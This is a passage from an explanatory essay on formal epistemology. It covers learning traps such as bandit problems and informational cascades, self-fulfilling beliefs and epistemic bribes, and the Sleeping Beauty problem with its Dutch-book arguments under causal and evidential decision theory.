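and B looks better than A as long as these odds are above 1. She therefore starts with B, which she expects to pay 54 percent of the time. If she simply maximizes the next payoff, she will stay with B while its successes at least equal its failures. Once it is one failure behind, the odds fall to about 0.64 and her credence that B is good falls to 0.39. She now expects it to pay only 46 percent of the time, so she switches to A. Pulling A reveals nothing about B, so she never goes back.

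How likely is this if B is in fact the good machine? Let x be the probability that failures ever outnumber successes. This happens at once if the first pull fails, which has a probability of 0.3. If the first pull succeeds, B has to fall behind by one twice over, once to get back to level and once more to fall below it, which has a probability of x². So

x = 0.3 + 0.7x²

which has the solutions 1 and 3/7. Since B tends to gain successes faster than failures, 3/7 is the right one. The agent abandons the better machine for ever about 43 percent of the time.

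Her credence of 0.39 is still what it should be. If B is good 60 percent of the time, then out of 1,000 agents like her, about 257 of the 600 with a good machine will abandon it, as will all 400 with a bad one. So 39 percent of the 657 who abandon their machine had a good one. These agents have drawn the right conclusion from their evidence, and they choose correctly if only the next payoff matters, but they never find out which kind of machine they abandoned.

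A more patient agent will accept some losses now to learn something useful for later. If she waits until B is k failures behind, she abandons a good machine with probability (3/7)^k. If she values each payoff 10 percent less than the one before it, the best policy is to wait until B is two behind, and she makes the mistake 18 percent of the time. If she discounts by only 1 percent, she should wait until B is five behind, and the figure falls to 1.4 percent. The probability is above zero for every k, and as long as she discounts the future at all, there is some k at which another pull of B costs her more than she expects to gain from it.

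Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because the agent has to give up a pull of A to get evidence about B. An agent who cared only about the truth would keep pulling B forever and would almost certainly learn how well it pays, but she would expect to earn less.

### Copying other people

The agent could learn about B without playing it herself by watching someone else play and seeing what they won. But we often see only what other people choose. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that people who sensibly learn from each other's choices can all make the same mistake. They called this an *informational cascade*. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

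Suppose people arrive one at a time at two neighbouring restaurants, one of which is better. At first, each restaurant is equally likely to be the better one. Everyone has a private tip that is right 70 percent of the time. They can see where earlier diners went, but not what tips they had. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own tip.

The first diner follows her tip. The second follows his too, because the evidence is balanced if his tip disagrees with her choice. If both go to the left-hand restaurant, the third diner knows that both their tips favoured it. Even if her own tip favours the right-hand one, she is 70 percent confident of the left, with two tips against one, and goes there. Since she would have gone left whatever her tip was, the fourth diner learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

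If the first two choose differently, their tips cancel out and the next pair starts over. A pair has a 9 percent chance of both being wrong and a 49 percent chance of both being right, so the first pair to agree is wrong about 16 percent of the time (0.09/0.58). When that pair is wrong, everyone who comes later eats at the worse restaurant. If the first hundred diners had pooled their tips instead, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in 10,000.

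Everyone in the queue conditionalizes correctly and maximizes expected utility, but nobody has a reason to make an informative choice. If the third diner followed a tip to go right, she would help those behind her but expect a worse meal herself.

This kind of cascade is fragile, because everyone knows it depends on only two tips. If a published review that was right 95 percent of the time favoured the other restaurant, the next diner would go there whatever her own tip was. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that a mistaken herd can't last forever if people occasionally get private evidence strong enough to outweigh any crowd.

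### Do markets favour accurate beliefs?

Even if many people never correct their beliefs, they might lose their money to people with more accurate ones. Market prices would then come to reflect the more accurate beliefs. In "If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?" (2006), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that this happens in *complete markets*, where people can trade on every contingency, if the traders are equally patient and the economy's total resources neither grow without limit nor dwindle to nothing. Traders whose beliefs remain less accurate than somebody else's end up with a share of the wealth that shrinks towards zero, whatever their attitude to risk.

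Suppose the dogmatic gambler and her companion start with equal wealth and bet each time the coin has landed tails three times in a row. Before each bet, both spend the same fraction of their wealth. Each then divides the rest between tickets on heads and tails in proportion to their own credences, which is the best policy for someone who gets the same utility from every doubling of her wealth. Her wealth relative to his is multiplied by 0.7/0.5 when the coin lands heads and by 0.3/0.5 when it lands tails, so one heads and one tails together multiply it by 0.84. After 50 of each, she has about a six-thousandth of his wealth.

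Traders' shares of wealth change by the same arithmetic as credences in rival hypotheses do under conditionalization. The limitation is also the same, because if nobody in the market has accurate beliefs, the money still goes to whoever is least wrong. Accuracy is measured by the logarithmic score, since a trader's returns depend on the share of her money she staked on what actually happened.

The companion also needs to be as patient as the gambler. If the companion spends 10 percent of his wealth before each bet and the gambler spends only 1 percent of hers, she will eventually own nearly everything despite her bad bets. Each time, her saving multiplies her wealth relative to his by 1.1, while her mistake multiplies it by about 0.92 on average.

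Blume and Easley found that accurate beliefs may bring no advantage in *incomplete markets*, where people can't trade on everything they disagree about. If nobody will take bets on the coin, the gambler's mistake costs her nothing. Some mistakes may even make people richer. Suppose the only way to save is to buy shares in a farm, and one woman expects better harvests than she will get. If her optimism leads her to save more than a neighbour who forecasts correctly, she may come to own most of the farm. With a complete set of markets, the neighbour could profit by betting against her forecast.

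## What if holding a belief changes what is true?

More tosses can correct the gambler because the coin behaves the same way whatever she thinks of it. But beliefs about people often affect whether they come true. A speaker who expects to stumble over her words is more likely to do so, and a climber who trusts his footing may be steadier as a result. In 2013 Hilary Greaves, who had earlier defended conditionalization with David Wallace, described several cases in which a person's credences affect the facts they are about. She argued that anyone who treats rational belief as the pursuit of accuracy must approve of some beliefs that look clearly irrational.

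### Promotion, Leap and Imps

To keep the sums short, we can leave negations out of the Brier score and count each claim once.

In the case called Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence. Alice is useless at acting, so only a real lack of confidence will help her. If x is her credence that she will get the promotion, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. With a credence of 0.2 she has a chance of 0.8, so her credence is too low, but if she raises it to 0.8, her chance drops to 0.2. The two match only at 1/2. Her expected score is

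(1 − x) × (1 − x)² + x × x² = 1 − 3x + 3x²

which is lowest, at 0.25, when x is 1/2.

In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. His chance of clearing it is exactly his credence x that he will. Every credence now matches the chance, but they don't all have the same expected score, which is

x × (1 − x)² + (1 − x) × x² = x(1 − x)

This is 0.25 at a credence of 1/2 and 0 at either extreme. If Bob is certain that he will get across, he will, and if he is certain that he will fall, he will. He has an obvious reason to prefer the first, but he would be perfectly accurate either way.

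Imps is the hardest case. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If x is her credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − 0.5x. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 0.5, which gives an inaccuracy of 0.25 per child and 2.5 in total. If she can somehow be certain that there is *no* child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. Her total inaccuracy is then 1, because she is completely wrong about the first child and completely right about the other ten.

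Halfway measures help her partly. If she always gives the ten children credences that match their chances, her expected total is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (1 − x/2) × (x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

which rises steadily from 1 to 2.5 as x goes from 0 to 1. Greaves calls the offer an *epistemic bribe*. Unlike money or comfort, it pays in accuracy, so a person who cares only about accuracy can't dismiss it as irrelevant.

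### Counting the effects of a belief

Savage intended his version of expected utility only for states of the world that don't depend on the act. Otherwise a hungry cook could reason that she should leave the oven off, because she will either eat well tonight or go hungry, and in both cases she saves on gas. Causal and evidential decision theory avoid this mistake by letting the probability of each outcome depend on the act. The same approach works for comparing credences. An evidential theory weights each possible score by how likely it is *given* that the person adopts those credences, and a causal theory by how likely it would be *if* she adopted them.

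In Greaves's three cases, the credence causes the chance and everybody knows how, so evidential and causal theories agree. Alice should have a credence of 1/2, Bob should have 0 or 1, and Emily should deny what she sees. The theories can disagree when a belief is only a sign of the fact. Suppose strong legs make people both confident and good at jumping, but confidence itself has no effect on the jump. Under an evidential theory, it might still be rational for Bob to be certain, because people who are certain usually get across. Under a causal theory, he should estimate how strong his legs are.

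Neither theory protects Emily's belief about the child in front of her, because each depends only on her total inaccuracy over all the claims. Replacing the Brier score with another measure would not solve the problem. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, point out that this particular bribe would increase total inaccuracy on some measures, but that for any measure we can design a bribe that would reduce it.

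### Caie's handstand and Berker's ban

In the same year, the philosopher Michael Caie used similar reasoning to argue against coherence. Carr gives a simple version in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that she will manage a handstand if her credence in success is 0.5 or less, and will fail if it is higher. We have to score both her credence in success and her credence in failure, because the question is whether they should add up to 1.

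Her best coherent credences are 0.5 in success and 0.5 in failure. With these, she succeeds and scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. But if she keeps her credence in success at 0.5 and lowers her credence in failure to 0, she still succeeds and scores only 0.25. Caie concluded that rationality sometimes requires incoherent credences.

Joyce's dominance theorem remains true. For example, credences of 0.75 and 0.25 are more accurate than 0.5 and 0 whether or not she succeeds. Their inaccuracy is 0.125 rather than 0.25 if she succeeds, and 1.125 rather than 1.25 if she fails. But if she adopted them, she would fail and her inaccuracy would be 1.125, so they are more accurate than her present credences in both states only as long as she doesn't hold them.

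Emily's case suggests a more general complaint. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects to any theory that derives what we ought to believe from the value of having true beliefs. Ethical theories that start from the value of outcomes tend to support harming one person to benefit several others, and Berker argues that their counterparts in epistemology support equally bad trades between beliefs. In his view, whether we ought to hold a belief does not depend on whether it leads to true beliefs about *other* matters.

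He also considers a belief that makes only itself true. A patient has evidence that 80 percent of people with her illness don't recover, but if she believes she will recover, she will. She doesn't seem obliged to believe it, even though the belief would be true. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* separates these two kinds of case, and a reply that works for one may not work for the other.

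Not everyone accepts the comparison with ethics. In *Epistemic Consequentialism*, Sharadin argues that the "separateness of propositions" doesn't support a ban on trade-offs if we model it on the separateness of persons. A patient loses his life when a surgeon kills him to save five others, but nothing happens to a proposition when Emily disbelieves it. *A defence of Epistemic Consequentialism* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn, 2014) defends reliabilism against Berker's arguments.

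A complete ban would also forbid trades that seem harmless. The man with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather would be more accurate overall if he moved both to 0.5, but one of the two would become less accurate, since it will either rain or stay dry. Joyce and Weatherson (2019) make this point in *Accuracy and the Imps* with a forecaster whose credences are 0.4 and 0.4. If it is always wrong to make one belief less accurate for the sake of overall accuracy, the man may keep his incoherent credences. Joyce and Weatherson suspect that every other argument for coherence would fail along with the accuracy argument, because all of them rely on faults in a set of credences taken as a whole.

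### Fitting beliefs to the world

Konek and Levinstein accept that only accuracy gives beliefs epistemic value, but deny that this means Emily should take the bribe. They start from an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the list and the detective's record both say butter but the man buys margarine, the man's mistake is in what he did, while the detective's mistake is in the record and is corrected by changing the record.

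We should judge acts by their effects, because an act is good if it makes the world fit our desires. A belief is good if it fits the world, and it gets no extra credit for having made the world fit it. Konek and Levinstein therefore distinguish the *act* of coming to have certain credences from the *state* of having them. They use causal decision theory to judge the act, and they judge the state by how accurate those credences are, given how things actually stand. A person is epistemically irrational if she prefers some other state to her own, or ought to prefer it given her evidence.

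Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She knows how the children behave and what her own credences are, so she has conclusive evidence that all eleven children will be outside. Credences of 1 in each of them would score 0, while hers score 1. She ought to prefer those credences, so she is irrational. She would do worse by switching to them, because the ten children would then each have only an even chance of coming out, and her expected score would rise to 5. But in their view, this is only a reason against the *act* of changing her mind, and so a practical matter even for someone who wants only accuracy. Building a particle accelerator can also make our beliefs more accurate, but nobody is epistemically irrational for failing to build one.

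The same test requires Alice to have a credence of 1/2, since with any other credence she can see that her chance differs from it. It allows Bob to have any credence. The yoga student can't pass it. Whenever her credence in success is 0.5 or less, she knows that she will succeed and ought to prefer a credence of 1, and whenever it is higher, she knows that she will fail. Konek and Levinstein accept that some situations leave a person no rational option, and think this happens in practical life too. In their example, Betsy ought to change her attitude toward two buttons, whatever that attitude is. The buttons put money into her bank account and can detect which one she prefers. The one she prefers will pay her $50, and the other $100. If she has no preference, the first button will pay $10 and the second nothing.

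Their treatment of Emily needs one more assumption. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her and that the other ten will come out, then by her own credences she expects a perfect score of 0 and prefers her state to every other. Konek and Levinstein add a rule that a person who knows the chances should use them instead of her own credences to estimate how accurate a state is. They concede that the rule is not fully general, because it would give the wrong answer if Emily could gain accuracy by having false beliefs about the chances.

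It is also unclear why someone pursuing accuracy should ignore the effects of her beliefs. Konek and Levinstein compare her to someone choosing a birthday present for his partner. He could give his partner socks and a pill that makes her want them. She would then get what she wanted, but he would do better to consider what she already likes. Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, offers a comparison that suggests the effects do matter. A car trader can buy a new car or a used one with the same current market value, but the new car will lose value as soon as he owns it. If he wants a valuable car, he should obviously take that drop into account, even though how a car got its price is not what makes it valuable.

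The partner choosing a present wants to respond well to somebody else's wishes, while the car trader wants to end up owning something valuable. Emily should refuse the bribe if rational belief is like choosing a present, but take it if rational belief is like trading in cars. The claim that accuracy is what makes beliefs good does not settle which comparison is right.

### Counting every proposition

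Joyce and Weatherson think that Emily should refuse even if she is like the trader, because the bribe doesn't make her more accurate. Greaves's total covers only eleven claims, one for each child, but anyone with credences in those claims is committed to credences in many others. Consider the claim that the child on the grass and the first summerhouse child are either both outside or both not. If Emily believes her eyes, she gives it a credence of 0.5, and its chance is 0.5. If she takes the bribe, she gives it a credence of 0, though it is certain to be true. The bribe does make her more accurate about some other claims. For example, she becomes rightly certain that the first two summerhouse children will both come out.

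There are 2,048 complete descriptions of which children are outside. If Emily believes what she sees, she spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 descriptions that include the child on the grass. One of these is true, and the squared gaps between her credences and the truth add up to 1,023/1,024, or just under 1. If she takes the bribe, she has a credence of 1 in the false description that everyone is outside except the child on the grass, and a credence of 0 in the true one. Her total is then 2, about twice as bad.

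Joyce and Weatherson prove that the Brier score ranks coherent credences the same way whether it is taken over complete descriptions or over every claim one can build from them. A bribed Emily is perfectly right about half of those claims and perfectly wrong about the other half, which is as inaccurate as coherent credences can be. A larger summerhouse wouldn't change this, and the result also holds for many other measures of accuracy.

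There are ordinary reasons to score people this way. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a single storm will arrive this week, and gives Wednesday a credence of 0.75 and Thursday 0.25. Another is certain that it will stay dry all week. The storm arrives on Thursday. If we add up the squared gaps for rain on each day, the first forecaster scores 1.125 and the second scores 1, so the second gets the better (lower) score despite ruling out a storm. If we instead score the possible weeks (storm on Wednesday, storm on Thursday, no storm), the first still scores 1.125, but the second scores 2.

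The result depends on how extreme Emily's bribe is, since she has to become certain of a complete description that her evidence rules out. Joyce and Weatherson give a subtler bribe that the result doesn't cover. A woman has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in two claims, and knows that these are their chances of being true. If she raises the 0.9 to 0.91, the chance of the second claim will become 1, and she can then be certain of it. The change lowers her expected accuracy on the first claim by 0.0001 and raises it on the second by 0.25. She still gains when every proposition is counted. If the two claims are independent, her expected inaccuracy over the four complete descriptions falls from 0.59 to 0.18.

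Most people would find this offer less shocking than Emily's, and Joyce and Weatherson doubt that anyone could accept it. They also suggest that rational belief is about having credences that *constitute* an accurate picture now, not credences that *cause* one. That would answer the objection the bribe raises, but it is close to Konek and Levinstein's distinction between states and acts, so a defender of accuracy still has to explain why the accuracy that credences cause doesn't count.

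### What does the expected score measure?

Carr also thinks that people should not consider the effects of their beliefs when deciding what to believe, but argues that this undermines the usual explanation of why accuracy matters. Carr's main example has the structure of Leap. A yoga student learns that her chance of managing a handstand will equal her credence that she will manage it. If conditionalization gives her a credence of 0.5, causal and evidential theories require her to move to 0 or 1, because only then can she be sure of being perfectly accurate.

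Carr gives three reasons to think that a credence of 0.5 can be reasonable. The student might have good evidence, perhaps from watching herself or from a neuroscientist, that she tends to stay unsure in such situations. Her evidence is also symmetrical between success and failure, so an even credence seems natural. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

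The arguments for conditionalization and coherence lead to the same conclusion about the student as Carr's, because they use an expected score that leaves out the effects of belief. The student has a credence of 0.5, so she calculates that a credence of 1 is equally likely to score 0 or 1. Its expected score is 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 for staying where she is. But she *knows* that if she had a credence of 1, she would succeed and score 0. The 0.5 can't be how inaccurate she expects to be if she adopts that credence, because it includes cases in which she fails, and in those cases she doesn't have a credence of 1.

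Carr concludes that the calculation compares the truth with a set of numbers, whether or not anyone's beliefs match them. Konek and Levinstein can reply that this is the right comparison, since a detective may ask how well a record would fit the facts even if nobody has written it. But this comparison seems useless to a person who wants her *own* beliefs to be true. If we count the effects of belief, we lose the general arguments for coherence and conditionalization. If we ignore those effects, we need a new explanation of why these rules serve the aim of truth.

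Ignoring them has another odd consequence. Someone might be certain that it will rain and certain that she doesn't believe it will. Because it could rain without her believing it, her credences can be coherent, and no alternative credences are more accurate in every possible state. But anyone who holds them must be wrong about whether she believes it will rain.

In reply to Caie, Joyce suggested at a conference in 2013 that we can praise an act and still criticize its result. If a pill would make someone take only the blue box in a future Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist may recommend the pill and call the later choice irrational. Likewise, it might be good for the student in Caie's case to adopt incoherent credences, even though having them is bad. Carr answers that this distinction doesn't help when a belief makes itself true. A student who is certain she will manage her handstand,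 and does, has coherent and perfectly accurate credences, so if anything is wrong, it is how she came to have them.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

In Leap and in Carr's main example, it isn't obvious which credence the evidence supports. Marxen describes more ordinary cases where it is clear. Sony has to take a mathematics course that requires unpleasant preparation. He will do well if he prepares and badly if he doesn't, and he will prepare unless he becomes too pessimistic. In similar situations, he has avoided this pessimism half the time. A credence of 0.5 that he will do badly seems right, and its expected score is 0.25.

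Now suppose that if he were very confident of doing badly, he would skip the preparation and have a 95 percent chance of doing badly. A credence of 0.95 would then have an expected score of about 0.05. Causal and evidential theories therefore require him to be pessimistic, although the belief's only merit is that it would come true if he held it.

Counting every proposition doesn't help Sony, because he isn't giving up one true belief to gain others. It may even strengthen the case for pessimism. If he were confident that he would fail, he could also be confident that his average would fall and his parents would be annoyed, and he would probably be right about that too.

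Joyce later proposed that a state of belief can show another to be irrational only if it is *ratifiable*, meaning that someone who adopted it would still consider it the most accurate one available. Emily's denial isn't ratifiable, because once she had adopted it, credences that also admitted the child on the grass would be more accurate. But if Sony became 95 percent confident of doing badly, his situation would support that credence. His pessimism is therefore ratifiable and can still count against his credence of 0.5.

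Pettigrew blames our intuitions instead. We usually judge a belief by whether it fits the evidence, because that is much easier than calculating expected accuracy and nearly always gives the same answer. In a case as bizarre as Emily's, this shortcut might well mislead us. Marxen replies that cases like Sony's are common. A man may be unsure whether he will use his new toothbrush again, but if he were certain that he wouldn't, he would throw it away and be right. A shortcut that failed in all such cases would not be very reliable, and it is hard to believe that he ought to be certain he won't use the toothbrush again.

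Konek and Levinstein's account does better here, since it doesn't require Sony to be pessimistic. With a credence of 0.5, he has no reason to prefer another state. But the same would be true if he somehow reached 0.95, so the account permits both. A case from Carr suggests that this kind of stability may have little value. Suppose the chance of some event will be 0.5 above or below whatever credence you adopt, unless you adopt exactly 0.79, in which case the chance will also be 0.79. Carr uses the case to argue against scoring credences by their distance from the chances, but 0.79 is also the only credence that would pass Konek and Levinstein's test. It is hard to see how the evidence supports that number over any other.

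Conditionalization at least forbids Sony to jump from 0.5 to 0.95, because he has learned nothing that would justify the change. But it can't correct a classmate who has been sure since childhood that he is hopeless at mathematics, so he never prepares and has done badly in every course. Unlike the gambler, he won't discover a mistake by watching what happens, because each new result supports his belief. The belief is accurate and fits his evidence, but he would probably have passed if he had not held it.

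## What if the same choice may be faced more than once without memory?

Confidence may help someone jump across a chasm, but it does not affect a coin that someone else tosses. It can still be hard to say what a person should believe about the coin if she might wake up once or twice after the toss and would not remember the first waking. Several philosophers have tried to work out what she should believe from how she should bet.

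### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whichever way the coin lands. If it landed heads, she then sleeps until the experiment is over. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance, and her awakenings feel exactly alike. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

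*Halfers* say 1/2. That was Beauty's credence on Sunday, and she already knew she would wake at least once, so waking seems to give her no new evidence about the coin. *Thirders* say 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment 100 times and got 50 heads and 50 tails, Beauty would wake 150 times, and only 50 of those awakenings would follow heads.

Adam Elga, who made the puzzle famous in 2000, gave another argument for 1/3. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so she should give "Monday and tails" and "Tuesday and tails" equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and nobody should favour one side of a fair coin before the toss. So she should also give "Monday and heads" and "Monday and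 tails" equal credence. All three possibilities therefore get the same credence, 1/3.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that waking gives Beauty no relevant new evidence. He set her credence in heads at 1/2 and split the other half equally between the two tails awakenings. But if she then learns that it is Monday and conditionalizes, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even if the researchers have not tossed the coin yet. *Double halfers* avoid this result by keeping her credence at 1/2 after she learns the day, so they must give up ordinary conditionalization in such cases.

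Some revision is needed anyway, because conditionalization does not suit *self-locating beliefs*, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is within a world. Someone certain that it is noon gives credence 0 to its being 12:01, but a minute later has to believe that it is 12:01.

One can also describe the disagreement as one about what Beauty rules out when she wakes. Suppose she starts with four equally likely combinations of day and coin. Waking rules out "Tuesday and heads", and heads is true in one of the three remaining combinations, so her credence in heads becomes 1/3. But she would be asleep on Tuesday after heads. If she never counted that combination as a possibility for "today", waking rules out nothing, and her credence stays at 1/2. The description of the experiment doesn't settle which combinations she should start with.

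### Betting at every awakening

In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock argued for 1/3 with a Dutch book. On Sunday, Beauty makes an even bet of £15 on tails. Each time she wakes, the bookmaker offers her an even bet of £10 on heads. If her credence in heads is 1/2 whenever she wakes, she considers all these bets fair. If the coin lands heads, she loses £15 and wins £10. If it lands tails, she wins £15 and loses £10 twice, so she ends up £5 poorer either way.

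A thirder would not risk £10 on heads unless she stood to win £20. On those terms, she gains £5 after heads and loses £5 after tails, so she does not face a sure loss.

The bookmaker must not exploit anything Beauty doesn't know. If he came only on Mondays and she knew it, she could tell the day from his arrival. If she didn't know it, he would be deceiving her about the bets, and anyone can lose money that way. Hitchcock therefore has the bookmaker take the same drug and sleep on the same schedule as Beauty, so he has to offer the same bet every time they wake.

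Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, agree that Beauty should bet as if her credence in heads were 1/3, but deny that this is a reason for her credence to be 1/3. In one of their examples, someone tosses a fair coin out of your sight and then offers you a bet on heads. If the coin landed tails, the money is real. If it landed heads, somebody has swapped your money and the bookmaker's for perfect forgeries. You should refuse this bet at any odds, because you can lose real money but win only fake money. Yet you have no evidence against heads, so your credence should still be 1/2.

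Their second example is closer to Beauty's situation. You will seem to receive two offers of an even £10 bet on heads. After tails, both offers are real. After heads, one is real and you hallucinate the other, but you can't tell which is which. When you seem to receive an offer, there are four equally likely possibilities. In two you lose £10, in one you win £10, and in one you neither win nor lose. The bet has an expected loss of £2.50, although your credence in heads is 1/2. It would be fair only if it paid £20 for heads, as in Beauty's case.

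The woman with the taxi fares also had betting odds that differed from her credence, because money was worth more to her in the rain. In Bradley and Leitgeb's examples, the amount really at stake depends on the coin, and the bettor can't see what it is.

A thirder can accept both examples. You seem to receive two offers whether the coin lands heads or tails, so a thirder who counts offers also gets a credence of 1/2 in heads. Your betting odds differ from that credence because the bet matters only if it is real, and the probability of heads *given that the offer is real* is 1/3. To reach Sleeping Beauty, Bradley and Leitgeb replace the hallucination with sleep, which they think gives Beauty no extra information. A thirder will answer that nobody can tell a perfect hallucination from a real offer, but Beauty can tell that she is awake. The examples therefore show that Beauty's betting odds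 need not match her credence, but not that her credence should be 1/2.

### Causal and evidential Beauties

Hitchcock's argument also depends on how a halfer makes her choices. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius pointed out that she will accept the £10 bets only if she follows causal decision theory. She knows that she would be in exactly the same position on her other awakening, so if she accepts now, she almost certainly accepts then too. An evidential decision theorist takes this into account and calculates

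1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5

so she refuses. A causal decision theorist reasons that accepting now has no effect on what she does on the other day. For her, the bet adds 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10, which is 0, and she considers it fair.

Briggs worked out in 2010 how this affects the whole dispute. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. The most she should pay depends on both her credence and her decision theory:

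| | Credence 1/2 | Credence 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | 50 cents | 33⅓ cents |
| Evidential decision theory | 33⅓ cents | 20 cents |

If the coin lands heads in 50 of 100 runs, she buys 150 tickets and wins 50 dollars, so she breaks even at 33⅓ cents a ticket. A causal halfer would pay too much, and an evidential thirder would pay too little because she counts the second tails awakening twice, once in her credence and again when she treats her choice as a sign of what she does on the other day.

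Briggs showed that the evidential thirder can suffer a sure loss as well. On Sunday, the thirder makes an even bet of £15 on heads. Each time she wakes, she accepts a bet that loses £20 on heads and wins £5 on tails. She counts the winnings from both wakings on tails, so she values this bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10, which is 0. She ends up £5 poorer however the coin lands. Causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from Dutch books, given some assumptions about what their choices indicate.

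Briggs concluded that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. On this view, Beauty's opinion about Newcomb's problem should determine her opinion about a coin, which is strange. Briggs admits that this mixes practical and epistemic rationality, but replies that the usual arguments for coherence mix them too.

One could instead conclude that a sure loss counts against the combination of credence and decision rule, without showing which is at fault. For comparison, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a case in which two people each decide whether to open a box. Each does better by opening, whatever the other does, but each can expect to lose $10 if both open, and they lose nothing if neither does. A causal decision theorist opens her box even if the other person is a clone who will do the same. Both then lose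 money, though neither has a mistaken belief.

Briggs also gave an argument for 1/3 that doesn't depend on bets, using a case invented by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum. A friend rolls a die and leaves a sheet of coloured paper in Beauty's room. If the roll is odd, the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, and if it is even, the colours are swapped. On Sunday, Beauty gives a credence of 1/4 to each combination of coin and die. If she wakes and sees red, she can rule out heads with an even roll, because in that case she would have woken only on Monday and seen blue. Only one of the three remaining combinations has heads, so on the usual version of the halfer's rule her credence in heads should now be 1/3. The same would happen if she saw blue.

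A sheet of paper seems unlikely to matter so much, since red and blue are equally likely after heads and after tails. A thirder's credence is 1/3 with or without the paper. Beauty could get the same effect without her friend by tossing her own coin ten times whenever she wakes, since she would be very unlikely to get the same sequence on both days. A halfer of this kind can keep her credence at 1/2 only if Beauty's two awakenings are exactly alike.

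The colored paper also causes trouble for evidential halfers. Buying a ticket when she sees red is good evidence that Beauty would also buy one when she sees blue, because the situations are symmetrical. Her credence in heads is now 1/3 and she still counts the other day's purchase, so she will pay only 20 cents. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, uses this kind of symmetry to construct a sure loss for evidential decision theorists, both halfers and thirders.

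### When correct credences earn less

Dutch books are only one kind of test. In 2013 the philosopher James Shaw described a more complicated game in which thirders seem to do badly. Each time Beauty wakes, she presses Left or Right. After heads she wakes once, and gets $400 for Left or $200 for Right. After tails she wakes on four days, and gets a single payment at the end:

- $200 if she always pressed Right, or pressed Left on Monday and Right at least once later;
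- $100 if she always pressed Left, or pressed Right on Monday and Left at least once later.

Beauty has watched many other people play, and they always pressed the same button every time they woke. She is therefore sure that she presses the same button on all her *other* awakenings, though she doesn't know which. A thirder gives a credence of 1/5 to heads and 1/5 to each of the four tails awakenings. If she follows causal decision theory, the two buttons have these expected payoffs:

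| On her other awakenings | Left now | Right now |
|---|---|---|
| She presses Left | $160 | $180 |
| She presses Right | $180 | $200 |

Right is better in both rows, so she presses it every time and gets $200. If she had always pressed Left, she would have got $400 after heads and $100 after tails, an average of $250. A causal halfer presses Left, because her credence in heads is one half and so she gives the $400 prize more weight. An evidential thirder also prefers Right, because she values a policy of always pressing Left at 1/5 × 400 + 4/5 × 100, or $160. Shaw took the game to favour halfers.

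In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) replies with a game that has no coin toss. Beauty wakes on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with no memory of the earlier days, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times.

Suppose again that Beauty is sure she presses the same button on the other two days. If that button is Left, pressing Right now raises her payment from $200 to $300. If it is Right, pressing Right now raises her payment from $0 to $100. A causal decision theorist therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have given her $200. She does badly even though her credences are correct, since halfers and thirders agree that she should give each day a credence of 1/3.

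Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time. If it lands heads, Beauty plays the game just described. If it lands tails, she also wakes three times, but gets $100 each time she presses Left and nothing for pressing Right. Since she wakes three times either way, everyone should agree that her credence in heads ought to be 0.99. She then expects to gain 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100, or $98, by pressing Right, so she presses it every time and earns $99 on average.

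If she got the coin backwards and had a credence of 0.99 in *tails*, she would press Left every time and earn $201 on average. In this game, any credence that leads a causal decision theorist to the better of the two policies is plainly false.

The Beauty who gets the coin backwards does better on average, so if we chose her credences by their average results, we would choose the wrong ones. She is not just lucky, like someone who wrongly thinks that red comes up two thirds of the time in roulette, bets on it once and wins. That person does not do better on average.

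One could blame causal decision theory. An evidential decision theorist with the correct credence would press Left, because she would treat her choice as a sign of what she does on the other days. Conitzer admits that the examples might count against causal decision theory but is unwilling to reject it because of them. Even so, Shaw's game can't be much of an argument against thirders if a causal decision theorist can lose money in a similar way when nobody disputes her credences.

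### When each choice counts separately

In these games, the best button to press depends on what Beauty presses on other days, and she can't coordinate her choices across days. Conitzer therefore considers *additive* games, which remove this problem. In an additive game, Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she does, and the amount each choice adds to her total doesn't depend on her other choices. Hitchcock's waking bets form an additive game.

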